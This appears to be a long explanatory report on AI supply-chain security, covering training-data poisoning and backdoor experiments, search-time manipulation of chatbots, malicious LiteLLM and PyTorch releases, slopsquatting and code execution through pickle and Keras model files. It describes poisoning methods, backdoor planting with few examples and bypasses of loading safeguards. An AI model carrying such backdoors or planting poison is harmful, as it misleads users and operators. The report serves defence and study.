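Anyone can buy advertisements to put text on other people's pages, but crawlers don't seem to collect that text. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that load advertisements. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside sealed frames whose text a crawler can't read.

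Poisoned data that gets into training may have little effect. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with added comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then gave them ordinary instruction tuning on clean data. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the poisoned models preferred the attacker's choice than clean models of the same size did.

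| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

Before tuning, the larger models were at least as easy to sway as the smaller ones. Tuning removed most of the effect from the two largest. The remaining two or three points may be noise, because the test had only 20 questions for each pair of companies. The comments were laid out like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily detect. When the researchers wrote them as plain prose, almost no effect remained in the two largest models after tuning.

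For the largest model, even the smallest dose, 0.001% of the training text, is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 surviving comments. An attacker would have to post on roughly 260,000 pages to get that many, and the resulting preference mostly disappears in tuning. This hardly looks worth the effort as a way of promoting a brand. A backdoor might be more worthwhile, since some backdoors have survived post-training, but Graf and colleagues did not train any models with backdoors.

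The 0.13% estimate is probably too high in one respect. For ethical reasons the team posted nothing on live websites, so they counted every page with a comment section as open to attack, even where a spam filter or moderator would have stopped the comment. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of pages with comment sections let people post without an account. The estimate also depends on one set of data filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

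The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a bad comment can pass if it appears below a good article. Planted comments passed at a similar rate to real ones (5.5% against 7.2%), and rewording the planted comments with an AI model over several rounds made no significant difference. A developer could instead remove comments during text extraction, but this would also remove a lot of useful discussion.

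### Contractors, volunteers and other models

An annotator has much more direct access than someone who leaves comments, because the developer has asked for the data and intends to use all of it. An attack can also need few examples. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a commercial model with 50 to 90 fine-tuning examples, which one person could write in a day or two. In the work on preference data that Clarke and colleagues cite, a backdoor needed about 5% of the human ratings, which is one annotator's share if a firm splits its ratings evenly among twenty people.

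An annotator who only labels X-rays can't add a trigger to the images, so they would have to use something already there, such as a mark that one clinic's scanner leaves on its films. The hospital could catch them by having a second person label a random sample, provided the sample includes some of the mislabelled images. If the annotator has mislabelled 60 images out of 6,000, a sample of 100 would contain one of them on average. An intruder in the firm's computers could make the same changes as a dishonest employee. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, has suffered a breach.

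Volunteers who contribute to a public dataset usually control the examples they submit and sometimes the labels. The organisers may know the volunteers only by user name.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text or labels produced by another model. One common method is to have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this rewriting. They planted comments on pages that had passed all the filters and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase them. Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of the pages and a trigger phrase in 6.7%, but false or biased claims survived in 65.3% and harmful answers in 70.0%. Rewriting works quite well against backdoors with odd-looking triggers but badly against misinformation. It also makes a false claim harder to trace, because the paraphrase no longer matches the original comment.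 The team did not test triggers that look like ordinary text, such as the file path that Hu and colleagues used.

A model that generates synthetic data can also poison it. The German habit in Clarke and colleagues' experiment spread through lists of numbers that would have looked normal to a reviewer. Anyone who buys synthetic data is therefore trusting both the supplier's model and the data used to train it.

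### Attempts outside the laboratory

Some people are openly trying to poison AI models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project, begun in January 2026, that asks website owners to hide certain links in their pages. A crawler that follows the links finds a practically endless supply of buggy code. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. A person involved told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies.

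It is unknown whether Poison Fountain has damaged any model. Landymore notes that few sites may adopt it and that AI companies may be able to filter out its code. The buggy code is meant to lower a model's general quality, and Halder and colleagues found that this kind of harm depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. The project would therefore need an enormous number of pages, unlike an attacker planting a backdoor.

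Other efforts are closer to self-defence. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) covers a typeface from a Brazilian design studio and a Danish type foundry that is meant to keep a site's text from scrapers. If it works as intended, developers who copy the site get useless text, which is more a nuisance than a targeted attack.

### False answers that come from web search

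Many chatbots search the web before they answer. A false page in the search results can change the answer even if it was never in the training data. This is search-time manipulation, and it is much simpler to remedy than poisoning because the operator can block the site. News reports often treat the two as the same thing.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries included the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. According to Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, members of a Reddit group that tries to mislead AI models had been spreading a story about Vance and rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit poisoning group has 46,000 followers, and counts the rabies story as a success. The story did mislead the AI, but probably not by poisoning training data. DuckDuckGo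 has models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral summarise search results, so the falsehood most likely came from those results.

The same confusion surrounds the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and similar sources. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a research group cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers believe it mainly targets AI models, since few people read the sites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data", meaning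 search results.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a smaller, peer-reviewed study, reports a much lower figure. In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. Almost all the citations came from questions about obscure stories that no reputable outlet had covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because better sources were lacking, and they criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and not publishing the full set. Their own sample was small, and five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard. Both tests used chatbots with web search, so neither can show what the models learned in training.

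In July, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers were still finding such citations. These again suggest that the chatbots found the material through search rather than in their training data.

### Propaganda in training data

There is also some evidence about training. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. It found 37 articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those articles are a tiny part of an archive that adds roughly two billion pages a month, but they number far more than 250.

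The archive may contain articles that a model never trained on. To test whether a model had trained on a known article, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the article's opening sentence and checked whether it could continue word for word. The test could not cover Pravda because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its material. But Llama reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

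Two other influence operations were less successful. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, but Llama reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tested. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built many of its sites so that the articles load only in a browser, so Common Crawl archived empty pages. Some Glassbridge press releases that didn't have this problem did appear in Llama's output.

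DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". This is fair if it means propaganda has entered a model's training set. But the RT article was ordinary state media, with no sign that anyone wrote it for AI models. Llama's ability to reproduce it also doesn't show that a chatbot built on Llama would present it to users as true.

Developers can exclude such sites if they know about them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. They believe they were the first to filter state propaganda in this way. The NSA suggests a more general approach for crawled data, relying on material that appears on many different websites. But French investigators linked more than 190 sites to the Pravda network, and a claim repeated on all of them would pass that test unless the developer knew the sites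 were connected.

### Confirmed harm

A theft in November 2024 is the closest case to proven harm from a current chatbot's training data. Someone asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency token. The program sent the private key of the user's wallet to a fraudulent website, and within half an hour thieves had taken about $2,500. They had published documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

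Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, tested whether this was an isolated case. They used the text of known scam pages to generate more than 265,000 programming requests, and gave them to four models without web search. On average, 4.24% of the programs the models wrote contained a malicious web address. They then took 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious addresses and tried them on seven newer models, which produced such addresses for between 12.9% and 47.3% of the requests. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the requests were designed to provoke the problem. About a quarter of the 1,377 requests also mentioned a scam address that the model could have copied, but excluding them changes the range only slightly, to between 14% and 49%.

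The most likely explanation is that the models had learned the addresses from scam pages in their training data. Chen and colleagues infer this from the output, since they could not inspect the training data. A model can also make up a plausible address that happens to belong to a criminal. The thieves caused a real loss, but they may have been targeting human programmers and not trying to poison a model.

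*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft's chatbot Tay lasted 16 hours online. Tay's case clearly involved learning, but Tay learned from its own users, not from an outside dataset. None of these cases shows the full sequence of someone planting material in a third-party dataset, a developer training on it and users being harmed. The lack of such a case is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor may go unnoticed and outsiders can rarely examine the data behind a commercial model.

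### Errors without an attacker

Outside data can also damage a model when nobody means any harm. For example, the speculator who bought a lapsed domain in CC3M filled it with advertisements. A developer who downloaded the listed images afterwards would have trained on those advertisements, paired with the captions of the missing photographs.

NSA lists several common faults in third-party data. The data may be inaccurate. Duplicates give some examples too much weight, and near-duplicates, which differ only in formatting or a typing error, are hard to find. If one copy ends up in the training set and another in the test set, the hospital would be testing its classifier on X-rays it had already learned from, and the accuracy would look better than it was. Without metadata, the information about how and why the data was collected, people can easily misread what a dataset contains. A dataset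 may also represent some groups poorly. If most of the X-rays come from adults, the classifier may do badly on children, even if every image is carefully labelled.

A supplier can also change the data without warning, for example by switching a measurement from miles to kilometres. NSA treats this as a form of data drift, a change over time in the data that a model receives. It advises operators that slow changes in a model's behaviour probably mean drift and sudden ones probably mean an attack. But NSA's own example, the switch of units, is sudden and innocent, so an operator who sees a sudden change should check for a broken data feed as well as an attacker. A backdoor causes no visible change until it is used, so the absence of change doesn't rule out poisoning.

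## How compromised libraries reach AI developers

Unlike a poisoned dataset, which does harm through what a model learns from it, a malicious library runs on the developer's own computers. It can copy the training data, change it, or collect the passwords to other systems. Most of the attackers described below wanted passwords and keys. These thefts also threaten data integrity, because a stolen key that gives write access to a dataset's storage would let an attacker plant 250 poisoned documents there.

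### What happens when a developer installs a library

Suppose a programmer at the hospital wants pydicom, the library that reads X-ray files, and types "pip install pydicom". The standard Python installer, pip, looks up that exact name on a package registry, normally PyPI. If the programmer gives no version number, pip usually takes the newest release that works on the computer. It also installs any missing packages that the release depends on, and any that those packages depend on in turn, so this one command may install dozens of packages.

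Some packages run code during installation, because pip has to build them on the user's machine and the build instructions are a program. Most run when another program imports (loads) them. A package can also install a startup file that Python reads every time it starts. Park (2026) points out in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, that code in such a file runs even if nobody uses the package. Since pip is a Python program, using it to try to repair the installation runs the code again.

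All this code has the same permissions as the person or automated job that runs it. On the hospital's training machine, it could read the X-rays, the labels and the model's parameters. It could also read the keys for cloud storage and the access tokens (long strings that let a program log in without a password) for sites where the hospital downloads or shares models. None of this requires a security flaw in the computer. Libraries always contain code, and downloaded model files can too.

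LiteLLM, the package at the centre of the two best-documented cases, is an especially valuable target. It lets a program send requests to more than 100 language models in a single format, and many companies run it as a gateway that stores their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts its downloads at over 95 million a month and lists popular AI tools that install it as a dependency, including MLflow, which teams use to track training runs. A developer could therefore have LiteLLM installed without choosing it.

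### The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free security scanner that many projects run automatically to look for known flaws. Attackers tampered with Trivy around 19 March. LiteLLM ran it in its release pipeline, the automated jobs that test, build and publish new versions. According to Integrity360, the pipeline fetched the scanner without specifying a version. The tampered scanner exposed the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

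The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that they sent both directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 1.82.8 also contained a startup file, which ran the code whenever Python started. The code collected files where developers keep secrets, including keys for remote login, settings for the main cloud services, database passwords, command histories and the wallets of nine cryptocurrencies (Willison, 2026).

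A mistake in the malware led to its discovery, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. The startup file launched a second copy of Python, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch investigated such a crash and reported the problem. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers tried to suppress the news by using a hijacked GitHub account to close the public discussion, and that they also made 70 of the company's private code repositories public.

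Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. *Security Townhall Updates*, which Dholakia and Jaff wrote for LiteLLM, says about 40 minutes, while Snyk says roughly three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further downloads. PyPI's figure is probably the best, since PyPI runs the registry and keeps its records. The first user reported the malware after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI acted 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

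In that time, PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or about 1,700 a minute. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of all installations had no fixed version and took the newest release. Users of LiteLLM's official container image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs) were unaffected because the image specified exact versions.

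### Confirmed losses and larger claims

The training-data supplier Mercor confirmed a breach and said that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen the company's data. The confirmed breach is serious even without that claim, because malware in a general-purpose library led intruders into a business whose product is training data. Theft would not be evidence that the intruders also altered data, but Mercor's customers would need trustworthy copies from before the breach to rule that out. A statement from Mercor that it knows of no changes would be much weaker evidence.

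In August, estimates of the damage grew. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes a 153-gigabyte archive in which the security firm Hudson Rock found data from automated build jobs at 2,488 business domains. The headline goes further than the evidence. Corgea (2026) cautions that the counts cover credentials that may have been exposed and don't show that all of them were used. Another security firm thinks that many of the organisations lost their credentials earlier, through Trivy, so the count could include organisations that never installed LiteLLM.

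Investigators linked the March campaign to a group called TeamPCP. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members.

### The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM's maintainers moved releases into a separate repository, replaced the long-lived PyPI token with short-lived ones and began signing their container images. Seven months later, attackers got another malicious version published, and this time the project's own pipeline built, signed and released it.

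*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the maintainers' account of the attack, describes how an employee accidentally published a configuration file on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system in which AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the keys they had to cancel, but nobody cancelled the master key. The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the file was published.

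The agent system contained a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's powers, although the agents only needed to propose changes. GitHub issues this kind of token after a two-factor login, so the attacker never had to pass a second check. The attacker used the token to run jobs that extracted more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

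The attacker then tried to make the release pipeline fetch its source code from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed that requirement the same week so that it could publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now approve a release, so the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang acknowledges that the owner's token could have removed the device requirement too, though at greater risk of discovery.

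Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The maintainers learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20, because the people with access to that registry were asleep. This time container users were affected too. The attacker's images carried the labels "latest" and "main-stable", which LiteLLM moves to each new version, so anyone who requested those labels received the malware.

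The public source code for LiteLLM contained nothing suspicious. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) compared the package with that source and found one added line in the build settings, which brought in three extra files. Two of them ran whenever Python started. One stole credentials, now including those for AI coding tools and every provider key in a LiteLLM gateway's database. The other contacted the attacker every hour for new code to run, which made it a backdoor into the computer (the ordinary security sense, unrelated to triggers in models). Automatic comparison with the source might have caught the change, but it would also have raised false alarms, because legitimate LiteLLM releases also differ slightly from the public code (Singh, 2026).

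The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but Park warns against treating downloads as victims, because automatic copies and build systems inflate the number. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, presumably to run those models at the victims' expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

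### Other hijacked libraries

In November 2026, attackers hijacked releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a kit for building AI agents, so a large company's name on a package does not guarantee that it is safe. Attacks on AI libraries go back at least four years.

In December 2022, a malicious package reached users of PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch hosted on its own server. Someone registered a malicious package under the same name on PyPI. The installer checked both places and gave priority to the PyPI copy, which collected login keys and other files from Linux machines. The malicious package was available for about five days over Christmas. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. The developers renamed the dependency and reserved the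 new name on PyPI.

In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images. According to PyPI's analysis, they proposed a code change from a branch whose name contained commands, which the project's automated jobs ran. The pipeline then published versions that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The maintainers removed these versions, but a few days later the attackers released two more using an old publishing token that nobody had cancelled. Two years later, LiteLLM also failed to cancel its master key.

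### Lookalike and invented package names

Hijacking a respected project is difficult, and most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages instead. Developers create about 700 to 800 new projects there every day, too many for staff to examine by hand. A common trick is typosquatting, where an attacker registers a name that resembles a popular one, such as "pydicon" for pydicom, and waits for typing errors. The October attacker used the same idea for a web address. The project's real site is litellm.ai, and the malware sent stolen data to litellm.dev, which was registered eight days before the attack.

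AI coding assistants are another source of wrong names, because language models generate plausible text and sometimes recommend libraries that don't exist. An attacker who notices which names the models invent can register them and publish malware under them, a practice often called slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked every package the models recommended. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names. Registering an invented name only helps an attacker if models recommend it again, so the researchers repeated some prompts ten times. The invented name appeared in all ten repeats in 43% of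 cases and in none of them in 39%.

The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and current assistants probably invent fewer names. The researchers also didn't register any of the names, so their rates don't show how many people would install such a package. An earlier trial gives some idea of that number. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, uploaded an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that several models had recommended by mistake, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months.

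An assistant can search the registry before it recommends a package, which catches names that nobody has registered. Once an attacker has registered the name, the same search makes the package look legitimate. It is safer to copy the name from the library's own documentation. Larger organisations can restrict installations to an internal list of approved packages. This would stop invented names and most typing errors, but would cause some delay whenever a developer needs a new package.

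### Fixed versions with hashes

The simplest protection against a hijacked release is to stop installing new releases automatically. Developers can do this by pinning each dependency to an exact version. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the version of every package, including dependencies of dependencies, and a hash of each file. If someone replaces a file under the same version number, its hash no longer matches and the installer rejects it. The common command "pip freeze" records versions without hashes, so its output doesn't protect against replaced files.

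A lock file made before 24 March would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, and one made before 21 October would have kept out 1.107.0. A lock file would also have stopped the false torchtriton, because its hash could not have matched that of the real file. The equivalent for container images is to request an image by its hash instead of a label like "latest".

Pinning has to cover tools as well as libraries. Users of LiteLLM's own container were safe in March because of pinned versions, but the project fetched its security scanner without pinning it, which let the attackers in. PyPI advises maintainers to pin the components of their release pipelines to an exact commit, an identifier that always refers to the same state of the code. A tag, the readable name of a version, isn't enough because its owner can move it to different code.

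A lock file records the hash of a release whether or not that release is safe. A developer who updated the file at noon on 21 October would have stored the hash of the malicious release, and every later check would have passed. Pinning therefore postpones the decision to trust a new release until the developer chooses to update.

### Waiting before adopting a release

Malicious releases of popular packages tend to be discovered quickly, so developers can avoid most of them by not installing very new releases. Developers can now set a minimum age in the installer, for example three days, and it will ignore younger releases. The table applies two such waiting periods to the incidents above and to Telnyx, a telephone library that the March attackers attacked three days after LiteLLM.

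| Malicious package | Time on PyPI | One-day wait | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 h 45 min | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Ultralytics, first release, December 2024 | About 12 h | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| False torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Helps on the first day only | Helps on the first three days only |

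The table includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so it overstates how well waiting works. Malware that stays inactive for a week would defeat a three-day wait, and attackers have more reason to write such malware as more developers adopt waiting periods. A lookalike package may also sit on the registry for months before anyone installs it.

Researchers scan new uploads whether or not anyone installs them, which partly answers the worry that nobody will find malware if everyone waits to install new releases. The worry has some support, because a user's crashing computer exposed the malware in the March case. PyPI also lets reports from trusted researchers trigger an automatic quarantine, as happened with Telnyx. For scanning to work, the scanner and the installer must extract the same files from a package. In 2025 researchers discovered that uv, a popular alternative to pip, could unpack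 a specially made archive differently from other tools. PyPI now rejects such archives and has found no sign that anyone used them in an attack.

### Isolation, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

Other defences limit what a malicious library can reach once it gets in. One is to build and test software in a separate, temporary environment without valuable credentials. In March, LiteLLM's scanner had access to the publishing token. Scanning and publishing in separate environments would have left the malware with nothing useful to steal, and LiteLLM has since adopted isolated environments. Isolation did not help in October because the attacker had changed which source code the pipeline fetched.

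Users of a library can also isolate it. The hospital could test new packages on a machine with no patient data, and let its training machine connect only to a short list of approved addresses. The stealer in LiteLLM 1.107.0 could then not have sent its data to litellm.dev. The accompanying backdoor looked up its instructions in a file on GitHub, which many developers would have on their approved list, but it still could not have reached the attacker's server.

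Isolation does less to protect the data from changes. The training machine needs both the libraries and the X-rays, so a malicious library could swap labels or add a trigger to images without an internet connection. A read-only copy of the dataset would protect the stored files, but the library could still alter the images in memory before they reach the model.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions its task requires. It would probably have made the most difference in October. LiteLLM's agents needed only a token that could propose changes to a few repositories. An attacker who stole such a token could have proposed a malicious change, but an employee would have had to accept it. The attacker could not have switched off the approval rules or acted as the organisation's owner. Under the same principle, the hospital's job that trains the classifier would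 be able to read images but not edit the archive, and would have no keys to other systems.

Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them. PyPI issues them through Trusted Publishing, in which the registry recognises a project's release pipeline and gives it a fresh token for each release. The March attackers tampered with Trivy about five days before they uploaded the malicious versions, and a token that had expired in the meantime would not have worked. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing afterwards. Trusted Publishing could not stop the October attack or the first malicious Ultralytics releases, because in both cases the approved pipeline requested a fresh token in the usual way.

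The credentials that mattered in October, the master key and the owner's token, were still long-lived. When credentials don't expire on their own, someone must cancel them as soon as they might have leaked. Datadog Security Labs advised anyone who had installed one of the March releases to treat every credential on the machine as stolen, and LiteLLM gave the same advice in October. Deleting the package is not enough, because the attacker may already have copied the credentials.

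### Fewer dependencies

Every additional library adds another group of people whose accounts an attacker could steal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each package has a 0.1% chance of a malicious release in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n packages has one is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

With 50 packages this is about 5%, and with 200 it is about 18%. Real attacks aren't independent. In the March campaign, for example, attackers used credentials stolen from one project to attack the next. The exact figures therefore mean little, but halving the number of packages would still remove many routes into the system.

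In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of over 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM connects its users to Mistral's models and could easily have included that library. LiteLLM reported that it was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, using a general-purpose web library that it already used for other providers.

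This approach has limits, since a hospital that wrote its own software for reading medical images would probably introduce more errors than it avoided. The easiest packages to remove are those that save only a few lines of code and those that are installed but no longer used. A bill of materials, which lists all the components of a system, helps to find them.

### Updating quickly or waiting

Pinning and waiting both leave developers on older versions, which have known flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier. This was sensible advice against the malware, but Dholakia and Jaffer later disclosed, in *Security Update*, a serious flaw in every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6. It let an outsider read and change the gateway's database, which holds the provider keys. Users had little time to react, as SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within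 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* reports.

On 15 October, Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, passed on advice to install a patch immediately. Six days later, users whose systems installed the newest version as soon as it was released were the most at risk. The maintainers then told users to stay on version 1.106.2. They were already giving paying customers fixes for flaws that they planned to disclose on 27 October.

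FutureSearch, whose engineer had first flagged the March malware, made a habit, out of caution, of staying a release or two behind. Its billing system later broke because of a fault in LiteLLM, and the company discovered that the fix had already been available for three weeks when it deployed the older version.

The usual compromise is to treat security fixes differently from other updates. PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with a tool that checks installed packages against published flaws. The widely used update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait by default when an update fixes a known flaw. Skipping the wait carries a small risk of installing a malicious release, but it sooner fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. This makes more sense for a gateway that faces the internet than for an offline training machine, where few outsiders could exploit the flaw anyway.

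The length of the wait also matters. A one-day wait would have avoided every malicious release in the table except the false torchtriton, and would still have ended before attackers began to exploit the March version's flaw, which took them 36 hours. Maintainers can ease the conflict by releasing a fix some time before they describe the flaw, as LiteLLM did in that case, so that part of the waiting period has passed by the time the flaw becomes public.

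Even an unexplained fix can reveal the flaw, however, because attackers can compare the old and new code. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents have made this so fast that attackers can immediately use a public patch to work out an attack. It now sends fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry first and publishes them later. This gives the registry's customers time to test and install a fix. The October malware also never reached LiteLLM's private enterprise release. But users of the public version stay exposed for longer, and must trust that nobody with early access will pass the fix to an attacker.

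## Model files, data loaders and training code that can be turned against the user

A developer who has vetted every library can still run unvetted code by opening a model. Many model files contain instructions that the computer carries out during loading, and models and datasets may also come with their own scripts. When this code is malicious, it usually attacks the computer. Malicious code in the training program can instead change what the model learns without altering the dataset.

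### Files that run code when opened

To share a trained model, a developer has to turn objects in the computer's memory into a file, a step called serialisation. Python's built-in method, pickle, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small interpreter inside Python follows these instructions in order when someone loads the file. Many only create simple values, such as a number or a list, but others import a function by name and call it with values stored in the file. Libraries need this to rebuild their own kinds of object, for example by calling a function that turns a block of numbers into part of a network.

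A pickle file can call any function when it is loaded, including one that passes commands to the operating system. An attacker can use this to run a command with the permissions of whoever opens the file. The file can still produce a working model, so the user might notice nothing.

These dangers have been public knowledge since 2011, but pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the repositories (project folders) with at least 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, and found that about 44.9% contained a pickle file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 9.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes older repositories and is based on file names alone. Still, new projects seem to be moving away from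 pickle, though the exceptions include a model from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

### Formats that hold only numbers

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, stores a model's parameters as labelled blocks of numbers. It has no instruction for calling a function, so a file can't run code unless the program that reads it has a bug. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed independent security audits.

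Besides the parameters, the hospital needs code that defines the network's layers and prepares the images. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, observe that formats like safetensors "merely shift the trust problem" to that code. Safetensors removes a real risk with little drawback if the code belongs to a library that the hospital already uses, but much of the risk remains if the code comes from the same stranger as the parameters.

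PyTorch's weights-only loading is a compromise for existing pickle files. It follows the file's instructions but allows only a short list of functions, and rejects any file that calls another. It has been the default since version 2.6. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. They also checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one file it would reject. Some libraries switch it off so that their models will load, and their users may not realise this.

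Government agencies recommend both approaches, but their claim that these rarely have significant downsides is too optimistic about weights-only loading. Kellas and colleagues' own tool, PickleBall, reduces the problem by working out from a library's source code which functions its models need. It blocked the same 84 malicious models and refused 51 harmless ones.

### Flaws in the safeguards

Ordinary programming mistakes can make a safe setting unsafe. In April 2025, a flaw in weights-only loading became public. A malicious file could run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the setting on, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, pointed out that people used the setting because PyTorch's documentation described it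 as safe, according to the advisory text in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*.

Keras, another popular framework, had a similar problem. Its newer files describe a model's layers in plain text, and a setting called safe mode is meant to block any code embedded in them. Digregorio and colleagues found several ways around safe mode. The first worked because Keras looked up each layer by the name given in the file without properly checking that the name belonged to a layer. A malicious file could name an ordinary Python function instead, and Keras would call it. Version 3.9 restricted the lookup to trusted modules, but the researchers got past this by using Keras's own internal functions, one of which could switch safe mode off.

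They also found that Keras ignored safe mode for files in its older format, without any warning. When they reported this, Google's security team replied that it no longer treated safe mode as "a security boundary". The Keras developers still fixed the problem in version 3.11.3.

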